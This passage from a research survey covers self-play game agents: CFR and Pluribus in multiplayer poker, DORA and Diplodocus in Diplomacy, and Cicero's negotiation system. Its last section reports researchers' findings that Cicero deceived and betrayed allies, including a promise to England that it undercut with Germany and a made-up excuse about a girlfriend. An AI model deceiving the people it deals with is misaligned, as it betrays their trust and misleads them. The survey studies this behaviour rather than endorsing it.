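The method, *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), starts from random play and keeps a running total of regret for every action at every decision. In each round of training, the program calculates how much more or less each action would have earned than its current strategy, and adds the difference to that action's total. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. If folding has a total of −5, calling 10 and raising 30, the program calls a quarter of the time and raises the rest of the time.

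The word "counterfactual" refers to how the program weights these differences. It multiplies them by the probability that the cards and the other players' choices would lead to this decision if the player were trying to reach it. The program therefore also learns about situations its own strategy currently avoids.

Low regret at every decision ensures low regret over the whole game, and average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. This holds for any number of players, but with three or more, low regret no longer implies a Nash equilibrium.

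### Three-player poker

Abou Risk and Szafron (2010), in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, tried CFR on three-player games anyway. After 100 million rounds of training on Kuhn poker, a player who switched strategies could gain only 0.0017 antes per hand, averaged over the three seats. CFR appeared to fail in Leduc poker, but MacQueen and Wright later came close to an equilibrium with the same algorithm.

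Abou Risk and Szafron then turned to three-player limit hold'em, in which bets have a fixed size. This game has about 10^24 states, so they sorted similar hands into "buckets" and had the program play all hands in a bucket alike. An agent with 16 buckets per betting round won both three-player events at the 2009 Computer Poker Competition. It won an average of 0.319 big blinds per hand against other teams' programs.

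The same agent lost heavily to two much simpler opponents. One raised at every opportunity, the other chose at random between calling and raising, and both ignored their cards. The agent lost 636 thousandths of a big blind per hand to them, while folding every hand would have lost only 500. An earlier version, with about half as much training, lost 725. Another agent by the same researchers, which distinguished only between above-average and below-average hands, won 734 against the same pair.

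In a two-player game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average to opponents like these. The coarse buckets may explain part of the loss, but the agent's success in competition was not evidence of a high secured payoff.

In *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Gibson (2013) looked for something CFR does guarantee in games like this. An action is *strictly dominated* if some alternative earns more whatever the other players do. In two-player Kuhn poker, played with a jack, a queen and a king, calling a bet with the jack or folding the king is an error. If the opponent never makes these errors, the first player should not bet with a queen either, because the opponent will fold a jack and call with a king.

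Gibson proved that CFR learns to avoid such errors, including those that become errors only once the other players stop making theirs. The proof requires that play keep reaching the decisions where these errors can occur, and that CFR rarely reach a decision where no action has positive regret. In a small tournament of two-player Kuhn poker, a strategy that avoided these errors and otherwise chose at random tied with three equilibrium strategies.

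The average of the strategies that CFR used in training can still be dominated. Suppose Row and Column each earn 2 if they both choose A or both choose B, and nothing if one chooses A and the other B. Row can also choose C, which always earns her 1.5. If the players alternate between A and B together, they each earn 2 every round and neither has any regret. But Row's average strategy is to choose A and B half the time each, which earns her only 1 whatever Column does, so she would always do better with C.

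Gibson therefore suggested using CFR's latest strategy instead of the average strategy in games with more than two players. In three-player limit hold'em, the latest strategy played better after 5 days of training than the average strategy did after 20.

It is unclear how much this guarantee explains. Ganzfried and colleagues point out that very few actions in full Texas hold'em are dominated, so avoiding dominated actions rules out little. In their experiment, an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker won more than any of ten programs from a class project. However, this game has infinitely many equilibria, and they used one that earlier research had identified as especially robust.

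### How Pluribus works

Brown and Sandholm aimed to make Pluribus consistently beat strong human players rather than play an equilibrium, because no solution concept from game theory seemed satisfactory for six players.

Pluribus first learned a *blueprint*, a strategy for the whole game, by playing against itself with a version of CFR. In each training iteration, it simulated a hand, then checked what one player's alternative decisions would have earned against the other players' current strategies. To make the game manageable, Pluribus considers at most 14 bet sizes at any decision, and the blueprint treats similar hands alike after the first betting round. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

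During play, Pluribus relies on the blueprint mainly in the first betting round. After that, it searches a limited distance ahead to find a better strategy for its current situation. A chess program can do this by estimating the value of each position where the search stops. In poker, the value of such a position isn't fixed, because it depends on how the opponents respond to the strategy that led there.

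Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the problem. If the search assumes that the opponent will choose each option a third of the time, always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy, but a real opponent could switch to paper and win every round.

Pluribus therefore assumes that each player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. The search then avoids unbalanced strategies because an opponent could respond with whichever version does best against them. Pluribus also works out how it would play every hand it might hold before acting on the one it has, so that its bets reveal little about its cards.

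This search allows for some changes in how opponents play, but it gives each opponent only four options and assumes that they choose in their own interest. It does not prepare Pluribus for opponents who would accept losses to hurt it.

### The matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, a single copy played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13, over 12 days. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played alone against five copies. Every participant had won more than $1 million at poker. The winnings below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

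| Match | Hands | Pluribus's average win | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one copy | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| of which Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| of which Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

These are high win rates against such strong players.

The two formats test different parts of the argument for trusting a self-play agent. When one human plays five copies of Pluribus, the human is the only player who wasn't there in training. If the copies are at an equilibrium, he can't win on average, so the losses of Elias and Ferguson are consistent with step 1, that self-play reaches an equilibrium. When one copy plays five professionals, the format tests step 4, that a deployed agent does well whoever it plays against.

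Pluribus's win against five professionals is less certain than its reputation suggests. The p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-tailed test, and the usual 95% range for the win rate runs from about −1 to 97. The case for Pluribus's superiority also depends on AIVAT, a statistical method that removes much of the luck from the results. *Playing the Player* (2025) shows that, before this adjustment, Pluribus had lost money to the professionals. Luck can easily outweigh an edge of this size over 10,000 hands, so the raw loss doesn't contradict the adjusted win.

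During self-play, Pluribus tried "limping", which means calling the big blind instead of folding or raising, and gradually gave it up for every player except the small blind, as human experts also advise. This agreement suggests that good play depends less on arbitrary conventions in poker than in Hanabi, so separately trained players are more likely to be compatible.

### What the matches left untested

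The professionals had little reason to form a coalition, because Brown and Sandholm paid them according to their individual results and did not tell them who else was taking part. The copies of Pluribus could not deliberately collude either, because the program has no information about who its opponents are. The matches therefore show how Pluribus does against strong players who each want to win, not what result it is guaranteed against five players working together.

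The experiments also gave opponents little time to study Pluribus. It never adapts to its opponents, so they can keep exploiting any weakness they find. Each professional kept the same alias throughout, so the others could track that player's habits, but the 13 professionals played fewer than 4,000 hands each on average. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the AI systems for Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 with experience.

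The evaluation also did not pit Pluribus against a program trained specifically to beat it, the kind of test that exposed KataGo's weakness in Go. Because people play poker for money, Brown and Sandholm did not release the code, which made it harder for anyone else to run such a test.

### Games built from pairwise contests

MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation for why self-play works in multiplayer poker. It starts from *polymatrix games*, in which each player has a separate two-player contest with each of the others. A player must use the same strategy in all of these contests, and her payoff is the sum of the results:

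uᵢ(s) = sum over opponents j of uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is player i's strategy, and uᵢⱼ is her payoff from the contest with player j. The game is *constant-sum* if the payoffs in each contest add up to a constant.

In such a game, correlation between her opponents' choices doesn't affect a player's expected payoff, because each contest she plays involves only one of them. This rules out the bet that broke the regret proof for three players, in which one player bet on whether the other two would match. If everyone's average regret is at most e, a player's best response to the others' average strategies earns at most e more than she averaged in training.

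Summed over all n players, the best responses earn at most ne more than the total payoff in training. That total is constant, so it is the same when everyone uses their average strategy. Since a best response never earns less than the average strategy, no single player can gain more than ne by switching. Self-play therefore reaches an approximate equilibrium.

An equilibrium alone gives no protection. In MacQueen and Wright's game Offense-Defense, the relaxed target loses 2β if both attackers turn on it. They therefore also require *subgame stability*, which means that at every equilibrium of the whole game, no player can gain more than γ by switching strategies in any single contest. In a constant-sum contest, one player's gain is the other's loss, so each opponent can lower a player's payoff by at most γ. A player's vulnerability is the most her payoff can fall below its training level.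 With n − 1 opponents, it is at most (n − 1)γ.

In Offense-Defense, γ equals β, because an attacker would gain β from the relaxed target if theirs were the only contest. With two opponents, the bound is 2β, which is exactly how much the target can lose.

Few real games split perfectly into pairwise contests. If every payoff in a game is within δ of the payoff in some constant-sum polymatrix game, the bound becomes:

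vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

The stability condition must then also hold at approximate equilibria. Both γ and δ need to be small for the bound to be useful.

### How close poker comes

Poker as a whole does not fit this description well. MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, shows this with three-player Kuhn poker. Suppose Player 1 always bets. Her average winnings, in antes, depend on the other two players as follows:

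| | Player 3 always folds | Player 3 calls only if Player 2 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 always folds | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 always calls | 0.5 | 0 |

Player 3's change of strategy doesn't affect Player 1's payoff in the top row but lowers it by half an ante in the bottom row. If Player 1's payoff were a sum of payoffs from separate contests, the change would have the same effect in both rows. In any polymatrix game, at least one of these four payoffs must therefore be off by at least 0.125 antes.

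But sensible players may never use most of the strategies that cause the trouble. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a game called Bad Card, in which a dealer gives one of three players a bad card and the other two good ones. If the player with the bad card stays in, she wins only if both of the others fold, so her payoff depends on the combination of their actions. But folding a good card is a dominated action. Once the players stop doing it, the game splits exactly into pairwise contests.

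Something similar happens in Kuhn poker. MacQueen used CFR to train 30 sets of 30 strategies from different random starting points. Among the strategies in each set, the game was never more than 0.0044 antes from a constant-sum polymatrix game.

MacQueen and Wright repeated the experiment on three-player Leduc poker with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026 antes per hand. When they played the strategies in each set against each other, the bound was always 1.9 to 3.1 times the largest loss they measured. In a toy version of Hanabi, by contrast, δ was 0.5, and an agent could lose its entire payoff when it played with separately trained partners.

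The Leduc results are encouraging, but all the opponents came from the same algorithm and differed only in their starting points. They also played fairly similarly, with no two strategies in a set more than 0.26 apart on a scale from 0 (identical play) to 1 (completely different play). The experiment did not include human players, other learning methods or coalitions.

Texas hold'em is too large for MacQueen and Wright's method, so they only conjecture that good players, whether human or trained by self-play, keep to a part of the game that is close to a stable set of pairwise contests. Even if this is true, it would not protect an agent from opponents who play outside that part. The 2009 champion, for example, lost heavily to two programs that ignored their cards.

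Another, simpler reason why poker might suit self-play is that many hands soon come down to two players. In Abou Risk and Szafron's tests, between 52% and 70% of three-player hands had only two players left after the first betting round. The rest of such a hand is a two-player contest over a fixed pot, although the cards each player is likely to hold still depend on the earlier betting. Unlike Diplomacy players, poker players also rarely need each other's help.

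### Multiplayer poker since Pluribus

Seven years after Pluribus, recent work on poker has not settled the questions its matches left open. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) lets researchers test their programs against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial agent trained by self-play that the paper describes as the strongest at no-limit hold'em. In 2022 this agent beat Slumbot, the 2018 competition champion, by 0.194 big blinds per hand over 150,000 hands. Both that match and the benchmark use two-player poker, where the minimax guarantee already applies.

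*SpinGPT* (2025), which describes a language model trained for poker, reports that even leading language models could not play competently from instructions alone. It attributes this to a shortage of high-quality poker hands in their training data.

*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tested language models at six-player hold'em and compared them with Slumbot in the two-player game. The Slumbot comparison used only 100 hands per model, far too few to measure skill. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, had the best result at 2.8 big blinds per hand, while GPT-5 had 0.1. The models are also older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

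Liar's Poker may be a better test of many-player skill than hold'em because nobody folds. Players bid on how often a digit appears in everyone's hidden numbers. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which combines a language model with a strategy learned by reinforcement learning for this game, points out that most players in a hold'em hand fold early. So it is unclear how well poker programs such as Pluribus would play if three or more players stayed in for every round of betting.

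## Diplomacy without negotiation: self-play agents meet strangers

Diplomacy games rarely come down to two players, as many poker hands soon do. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) stress in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that players must form alliances to win. Incompatible habits should therefore do more damage than in poker, even in the "No Press" version, where players can't send messages.

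The game also allows something close to a controlled experiment. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues used one learning method, DORA, to train agents for the seven-player game and for a two-player version with the same map and rules. The two-player agent beat top human players. The seven-player agent scored below average when it played against agents that had learned from human games, and seven-player agents from two separate training runs did badly against each other.

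### Agents that began with human games

DipNet, an earlier agent that Paquette and colleagues built in 2019, learned to imitate human moves from records of more than 150,000 games. They then trained a version of it further by self-play. The two versions had similar skill ratings, but the self-play version cooperated less effectively. When it supported another power's unit, its support made the difference between success and failure only 5.3% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the imitation version.

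Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) say in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that the self-play version also did worse among agents that imitate people. The published scores don't clearly support this. In Anthony and colleagues' tests, one self-play DipNet among six imitation DipNets scored 15.1%, slightly more than the even share of 14.3%. One imitation DipNet among six self-play ones scored only 8.3%.

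Anthony and colleagues' method, best response policy iteration, was the first to improve clearly on DipNet through self-play. It samples some possible actions for a player, estimates how well each would do against sampled actions of the other six players, and picks the best. It then trains its networks to imitate these choices and repeats. The strongest variant scored 19.4% when playing against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six of these agents.

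Anthony and colleagues ran each variant five times with different random seeds. When one agent played six copies of an agent from another run of the same variant, it averaged between 12.7% and 14.4%, close to an even share. All these runs began by imitating human games and continued to take at least half of their candidate actions from human-like play or earlier versions of themselves. This probably helped keep the agents compatible.

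*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, which combines an imitation model with search. On each turn, SearchBot uses regret matching, as many poker programs do, to approximate an equilibrium among likely actions for all seven players. It assumes that everyone will play like the imitation model after that turn. In 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website, its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and it ranked in the top 2% of players.

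Gray and colleagues also tested how much one player could gain against six copies of an agent. Two leading human players averaged only 5.7% against six SearchBots over 35 games. SearchBot was too slow to train an exploiter against, so they used a faster, weaker imitation of it, and the exploiter scored at least 42% against six copies. This result doesn't measure how much a single SearchBot can lose, because the six copies still average 9.7% each when the exploiter takes 42%, and they aren't trying to hurt each other.

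### How DORA learns

DORA uses no human games. It starts with two untrained neural networks, a *proposal network* that suggests actions and a *value network* that estimates every player's final score from a given position. An action is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units. On each turn of a training game, the program goes through these steps:

1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 actions for each player.
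2. The value network estimates the scores that would follow from combinations of these actions. This turns the current turn into a small game with its own payoffs.
3. Regret matching approximates an equilibrium of the small game.
4. Each player picks an action from its equilibrium strategy, or occasionally a random one from the list, and the game moves on.
5. Training adjusts the value network towards the equilibrium payoffs and the proposal network towards the equilibrium strategies.

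The program looks only one turn ahead, but the value network gradually passes information back from the end of the game to earlier positions.

An action that the proposal network never generates can't become part of an equilibrium, however good it is. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, Austria had more than four million possible actions, only two of which would destroy a French army that had broken through. DORA therefore also varies the orders of neighbouring units in the actions it already favours, and adds a variant if it does clearly better. This step adapts a method called *double oracle*, the "DO" in DORA.

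Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the loop, which considers every legal action and stores a separate value for every position, converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The proof doesn't extend to seven players, where regret matching guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium even within a single turn.

### Two players: superhuman but exploitable

In the two-player version, France plays Austria, and either side still needs 18 supply centres to win. Five top players, including the highest-ranked on the website, could practise against DORA as much as they liked before their official games. DORA scored 87% over 26 official games, with a standard error of 6 points. Adjusting for luck in DORA's random choices lowered its score to 78%.

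An exploiter that started as a copy of DORA and kept learning while the original stayed fixed won 90.5% of its games. When DORA also used double oracle to look for better actions during play, the exploiter still won 85.8%.

Like KataGo in Go, DORA was therefore far from equilibrium, and beating people didn't give it the minimax guarantee. But its wins show that self-play alone can find excellent tactics among Diplomacy's enormous number of possible actions, and these tactics work against human strangers.

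### Seven players: strong together, weak apart

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent among six copies of another. The margins here are one standard error:

| Lone agent | Other six players | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% ± 2.2 |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4 |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0 |
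| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% ± 0.7 |
| SearchBot, retrained | SearchBot | 13.9% ± 1.7 |

DORA's score of 11.0% among SearchBots is respectable for an agent that had never seen a human game, and it beat DipNet easily. But the score was less than an even share against SearchBots, which play at the level of good human players, whereas the two-player agent had beaten the best human players.

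SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs, far below the 14.3% average. DORA also scored below average when it was the outsider, so no single ranking by strength can explain both results. Six DORAs apparently play in a way that works well for them as a group and makes it hard for a player with different habits to score.

Two agents trained by the same method in separate DORA runs also did badly when each played alone against six copies of the other, so the problem isn't just a difference between human and machine play. Both can do badly in the seven-player game because the points that the lone agent loses go to the six copies. In a two-player zero-sum game where the agents take each side equally often, they can't both score below half.

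Conventions about who attacks and who supports are a likely cause, because six copies share them and an outsider may not.

The retrained SearchBot is a useful control because it learned its imitation model separately, using the same type of network as DORA, yet still scored close to an even share against six of the original SearchBots. So being outnumbered by six copies of another agent is not enough to cause a heavy loss. Agents that learn from the same human games seem to remain compatible, as in Anthony and colleagues' experiments.

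These results also give a minimum for DORA's vulnerability to new players. When seven copies of an agent play each other, each averages 14.3%. The second run's agent scored 3.2% against six copies of the first run's agent, so its vulnerability is at least 11.1 percentage points. The first run's agent scored 2.2% against six self-play agents that had started from human games, so its vulnerability is at least 12.1 points out of a possible 14.3.

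### Was DORA just undertrained?

Another explanation is that the seven-player agent needed more training. Seven-player games last four to five times as long as two-player ones, and each equilibrium takes about three times as many operations to compute. To save time, Bakhtin and colleagues used smaller networks and left out double oracle in an early stage of training.

More training helped one agent, which had learned from scratch without double oracle and scored 3.5% against six SearchBots. It was then trained with double oracle for a fifth as many updates as before, and its score rose to 8.0%. A larger network and a longer run might therefore have lifted DORA above an even share.

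But undertraining doesn't easily explain why SearchBot did so badly among six DORAs, which should have been easy opponents if they were merely weak. More self-play also lowered the scores of agents that started from human games when they played among SearchBots. The best of these agents scored 36.3% after 50,000 updates and 28.4% after 300,000. Self-play seems to be able to improve an agent's tactics while moving it away from habits that work with other players. Which effect is larger depends on where the agent starts and how long it trains.

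Three Diplomacy experts later reviewed games between people and a retrained DORA, without knowing which agent they were judging. One noticed "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone". Another thought that it misjudged people. When playing Turkey, for example, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. DORA's poor results probably reflect both weak tactics and habits incompatible with how people play.

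The separate runs may have reached different *equilibria*, as Bakhtin and colleagues suggest, but two agents that are both far from equilibrium can also be incompatible. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how much a specially trained player could gain against six DORAs, and the paper reports such a test only for the two-player version. It also compares only two seven-player runs, too few to show how much separate runs usually differ.

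Either way, DORA's excellent results with copies of itself were a poor guide to its results with others. In the argument for trusting a self-play agent, step 1 (self-play reaches an equilibrium) is therefore doubtful, and step 4 (a deployed agent does at least as well as in training, on average) is false. If the runs did reach equilibria, step 2 (separately found equilibrium strategies fit together) is also false.

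### Human-anchored training

Starting from human play slows the drift but doesn't stop it. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained an agent called Diplodocus with a penalty for moving away from human play. It keeps most of DORA's training loop, but replaces each player's payoff with:

adjusted payoff = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is player i's ordinary expected score, πᵢ is player i's strategy, and π₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. The *anchor* τᵢ is a fixed model that imitates human play. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far πᵢ is from the anchor by averaging log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)) over actions a drawn from πᵢ. The weight λ sets how much this distance matters.

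If Q(a) is the expected score from action a, the best strategy under this penalty chooses a with probability proportional to:

τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, but B would raise the player's expected score by 5 percentage points (0.05). With λ = 0.1, the player chooses B about 29% of the time, still close to the human pattern. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B about 97% of the time. If two actions are equally good, the player keeps the human proportions for any value of λ. The penalty therefore matters most where ordinary self-play has the least basis for choosing between conventions.

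### Why the agent treats others as more human than itself

No single λ suits every player, because people differ in skill and even average players avoid some of the blunders that an imitation model makes. To model a mix of player types, Diplodocus draws each player's λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in the search it uses during play. A player with a high λ stays close to typical human play, while one with a low λ mostly picks whatever scores best.

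When Diplodocus chooses its own action, it uses the lowest value, 0.0001. (On the first turn it uses higher values throughout, to vary its openings.) It therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from the others but chooses its response with few restrictions. The other players don't know which type they are facing, so Diplodocus models them as responding to the whole mix of types and not to its actual strategy.

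Bakhtin and colleagues took a simpler approach with an agent called BRBot, which they trained to find the best response to opponents that were all exact copies of the imitation model. Such an agent risks learning to rely on mistakes that the model makes but people don't. Diplodocus also learns to handle stronger opponents, because some of the types in its training put much more weight on winning.

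Two versions of Diplodocus used different mixes in training. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

### The 200-game tournament

To test the agents with people, Bakhtin and colleagues organised 200 games, each between one agent and six human players. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included an agent, but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games:

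| Agent | Average score | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA, retrained | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks are among the 43 participants, human or AI, who played at least five games. The margins are again one standard error, so a 95% range is about twice as wide. For Diplodocus-High, that range is roughly 19% to 35%, clearly above an even share. Its 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, but its 4-point lead over BRBot could easily be due to chance. The researchers say the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

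DORA's 13% is close to an even share, so it played about as well as the average participant despite learning without human data. That was far below the superhuman level that the same method reached with two players.

The comparison between Diplodocus and DORA doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Diplodocus also started from human games and didn't use double oracle. DNVI is a better control because it shares both features and the same type of network but was trained without the penalty. In games among a varied group of AI agents, DNVI scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, all with a standard error of 1 point. BRBot scored 18%. This is good evidence that the penalty itself helps, although five of the eight agents in the reference group used the same search method as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it.

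The penalty had to be part of the training. Using it only in the search during play, with networks that imitate people, barely improved the results.

The three experts also reviewed games by the other agents. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak".

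### What the penalty cannot guarantee

Human-anchored training helps an agent perform well with a particular population of players. It doesn't bound how badly the agent can do against other players. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that their method converges in two-player zero-sum games, but only to an equilibrium of the game with adjusted payoffs.

Such an equilibrium may not be an equilibrium of the original game, but a player can gain only a limited amount by deviating from it. Suppose a player is already using the best strategy under the penalty. Switching to a single action a would incur a penalty of λ × log(1/τ(a)), so the switch can't raise the player's ordinary score by more than that amount. Otherwise, the strategy wouldn't have been the best one. If people choose a once in a thousand times, the limit is 0.69 with λ = 0.1, which is most of the total score of 1. With λ = 0.0001, it is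 only 0.0007. A strong anchor therefore allows large departures from equilibrium, but weakening it does less to preserve human conventions.

This limit on what a player could gain by switching strategies holds for any number of players, if training reaches an equilibrium of the adjusted game. But with seven players, training may not reach one, and even an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee its payoff against new opponents. When a game has several equilibria, the penalty also can't always keep an agent at the one humans play. In Ge and colleagues' majority game, it only slightly improved the odds of the agent doing so.

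In Diplomacy, no training method could provide a useful guarantee against arbitrary opponents. Each power starts with three or four units, and if the other six all attacked it, they could almost certainly eliminate it whatever it did. Even a maxmin strategy would therefore guarantee only a score close to zero. An agent's results depend on whether the other powers are willing to leave it alone or work with it.

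The researchers designed the tournament to limit this danger. They concealed the agents' identities, partly because players might otherwise have joined forces to eliminate them, and paid participants by the hour to discourage collusion. These were sensible choices for measuring skill, but they mean the scores don't show how Diplodocus would do against people who recognised it and wanted it to lose.

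### Other uses of a human anchor

Later agents for Diplomacy without messages still rely on human play. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model to choose orders for one unit at a time. They generated its training data using a search with the same kind of penalty and DipNet as the anchor. The model beat Cicero at Diplomacy without messages after training on 1.5% as much data, though Cicero was built for the version with negotiation.

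Xu and colleagues prove that their objective leads to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and argue from earlier Diplomacy research that such theory carries over well to multiplayer games. But the DORA paper, which is part of that research, shows that the guarantee doesn't carry over. The methods may still do so, since Diplodocus and DipLLM both play well.

The same approach helps in the card game Hanabi. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports that agents trained without a penalty scored well with copies of themselves but poorly with an agent that imitates people. An agent trained with a strong penalty avoided this drop, although it scored lower with copies of itself.

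Driving also depends on conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play, rewarding them for reaching their destination and penalizing them for crashing or leaving the road. They tested each driver among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys. Ordinary self-play drivers caused a collision in 2.1% of tests. Adding an anchor learned from 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%.

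A small amount of human data can therefore help a lot, but it didn't improve every result. The anchored drivers left the road in 1.4% of tests, up from 0.6%. With only 10 minutes of human data, they caused fewer collisions than ordinary self-play drivers but were involved in more overall. The recorded vehicles couldn't react to the driver being tested, so these tests measured how well it fitted in with what people had already done, not how people would respond to it.

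## Diplomacy with negotiation: Cicero and language-model players

In the full game of Diplomacy, players exchange private messages in pairs before each spring and autumn move. They can discuss anything, from exact orders to whether a third player is trustworthy, but no agreement is binding. All players then reveal their orders simultaneously, so if an ally breaks a promise, the players who relied on it find out too late to change their own orders.

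Messages like these have no value in a two-player zero-sum game. If a message helps the sender, it must hurt a recipient who acts on it, so the recipient should ignore it. In Diplomacy, two powers can both gain from a deal, though either may gain more by breaking it.

Language also makes conventions a much bigger problem, because almost any word could stand for any meaning. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that self-play without human data may therefore fail with people, however much computing power it uses. In earlier experiments, agents that learned to communicate by self-play did well together, but people couldn't interpret their language. Training with varied partners helps in some cooperative games, but in the paper's supplement, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) argue that no set of partners could be varied enough to cover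 all possible languages.

### How Cicero works

Meta's agent Cicero instead learned its language from people. Its designers had records of 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included conversations, with almost 13 million messages in total. They trained a fairly small language model on these messages and connected it to a planning program. On each turn, Cicero goes through these steps:

1. An imitation model predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far.
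2. A search adjusts these predictions, using the same kind of human-anchored planning as Diplodocus, and then picks good orders for Cicero.
3. For each message, Cicero combines its own planned orders with orders it would like the recipient to give. It considers only orders that the recipient might plausibly choose, and picks the ones that are best for Cicero. The designers call this combination an *intent*.
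4. The language model writes possible messages to fit the intent, and a series of filters rejects the bad ones.

Cicero repeats the planning every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits its latest plan.

In one position, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance that the English fleet would withdraw at 85% and pulled back its forces. When England refused, Cicero predicted an attack and kept its defences in place. When England agreed only if France also moved two armies away from the coast, Cicero withdrew its fleet but left the armies where they were. Cicero makes these predictions without a separate lie detector, by estimating what people usually do after such a conversation and whether the other player would gain by doing something else.

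The planning program learned to evaluate positions through human-anchored self-play. Simulating conversations in these training games would have taken too much computation, so the designers used a model of how all seven players' moves occur together in human games. This preserves some of the coordination that people achieve by talking.

In tournament games, filters for nonsense rejected 53% of the language model's messages. Other filters remove messages that don't fit the intent or that would make Cicero's planned orders less valuable, for example by warning a player of an attack.

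### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

The format suited Cicero in some ways. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which left little time for detailed plans, and the designers suspect that this helped hide Cicero's mistakes. Players also couldn't see each other's usernames, and nobody told them that a particular game included an AI agent. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human. They also feared that players would treat a known agent differently, because some people in earlier experiments had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. They informed all the participants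 afterwards. Cicero therefore earned its scores among people who took it for another person.

It is also unclear how much the conversations contributed to these scores. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Copies that could send only messages about game actions finished with 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, and the 95% range included zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Tactics mattered more than talk in these games, but people might be much less willing than copies of Cicero to work with a player who sends random messages.

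### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Cicero's designers describe it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based its messages on the orders it planned to give at that moment. They also left out the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied when training the model that matches messages to orders. They found these turns by estimating how likely the next turn was to begin with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". Experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plans before any were filtered out.

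*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) examined the game records and concluded that Cicero had deceived and betrayed its allies. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England support if anyone invaded the North Sea and, once England believed this, told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute technical failure, it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

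Part of the dispute is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, which doesn't require intent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, although its designers aimed for honesty. By this standard, the examples are convincing. The designers' method, by contrast, concerns whether a message matches Cicero's current plan. The conversations alone don't show what that plan was, but a change of plan can't easily explain the North Sea promise, because Cicero had already made its agreement with Germany before making that promise.

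Cicero's design allows all of these cases. It plans only its orders for the current turn, while the later moves in an intent come from a model that imitates people. A promise about next year is therefore a prediction of what a person might do, not a plan Cicero has made. The remark about a girlfriend had nothing to do with orders, so the intent did not constrain it.

### Honest messages and broken promises

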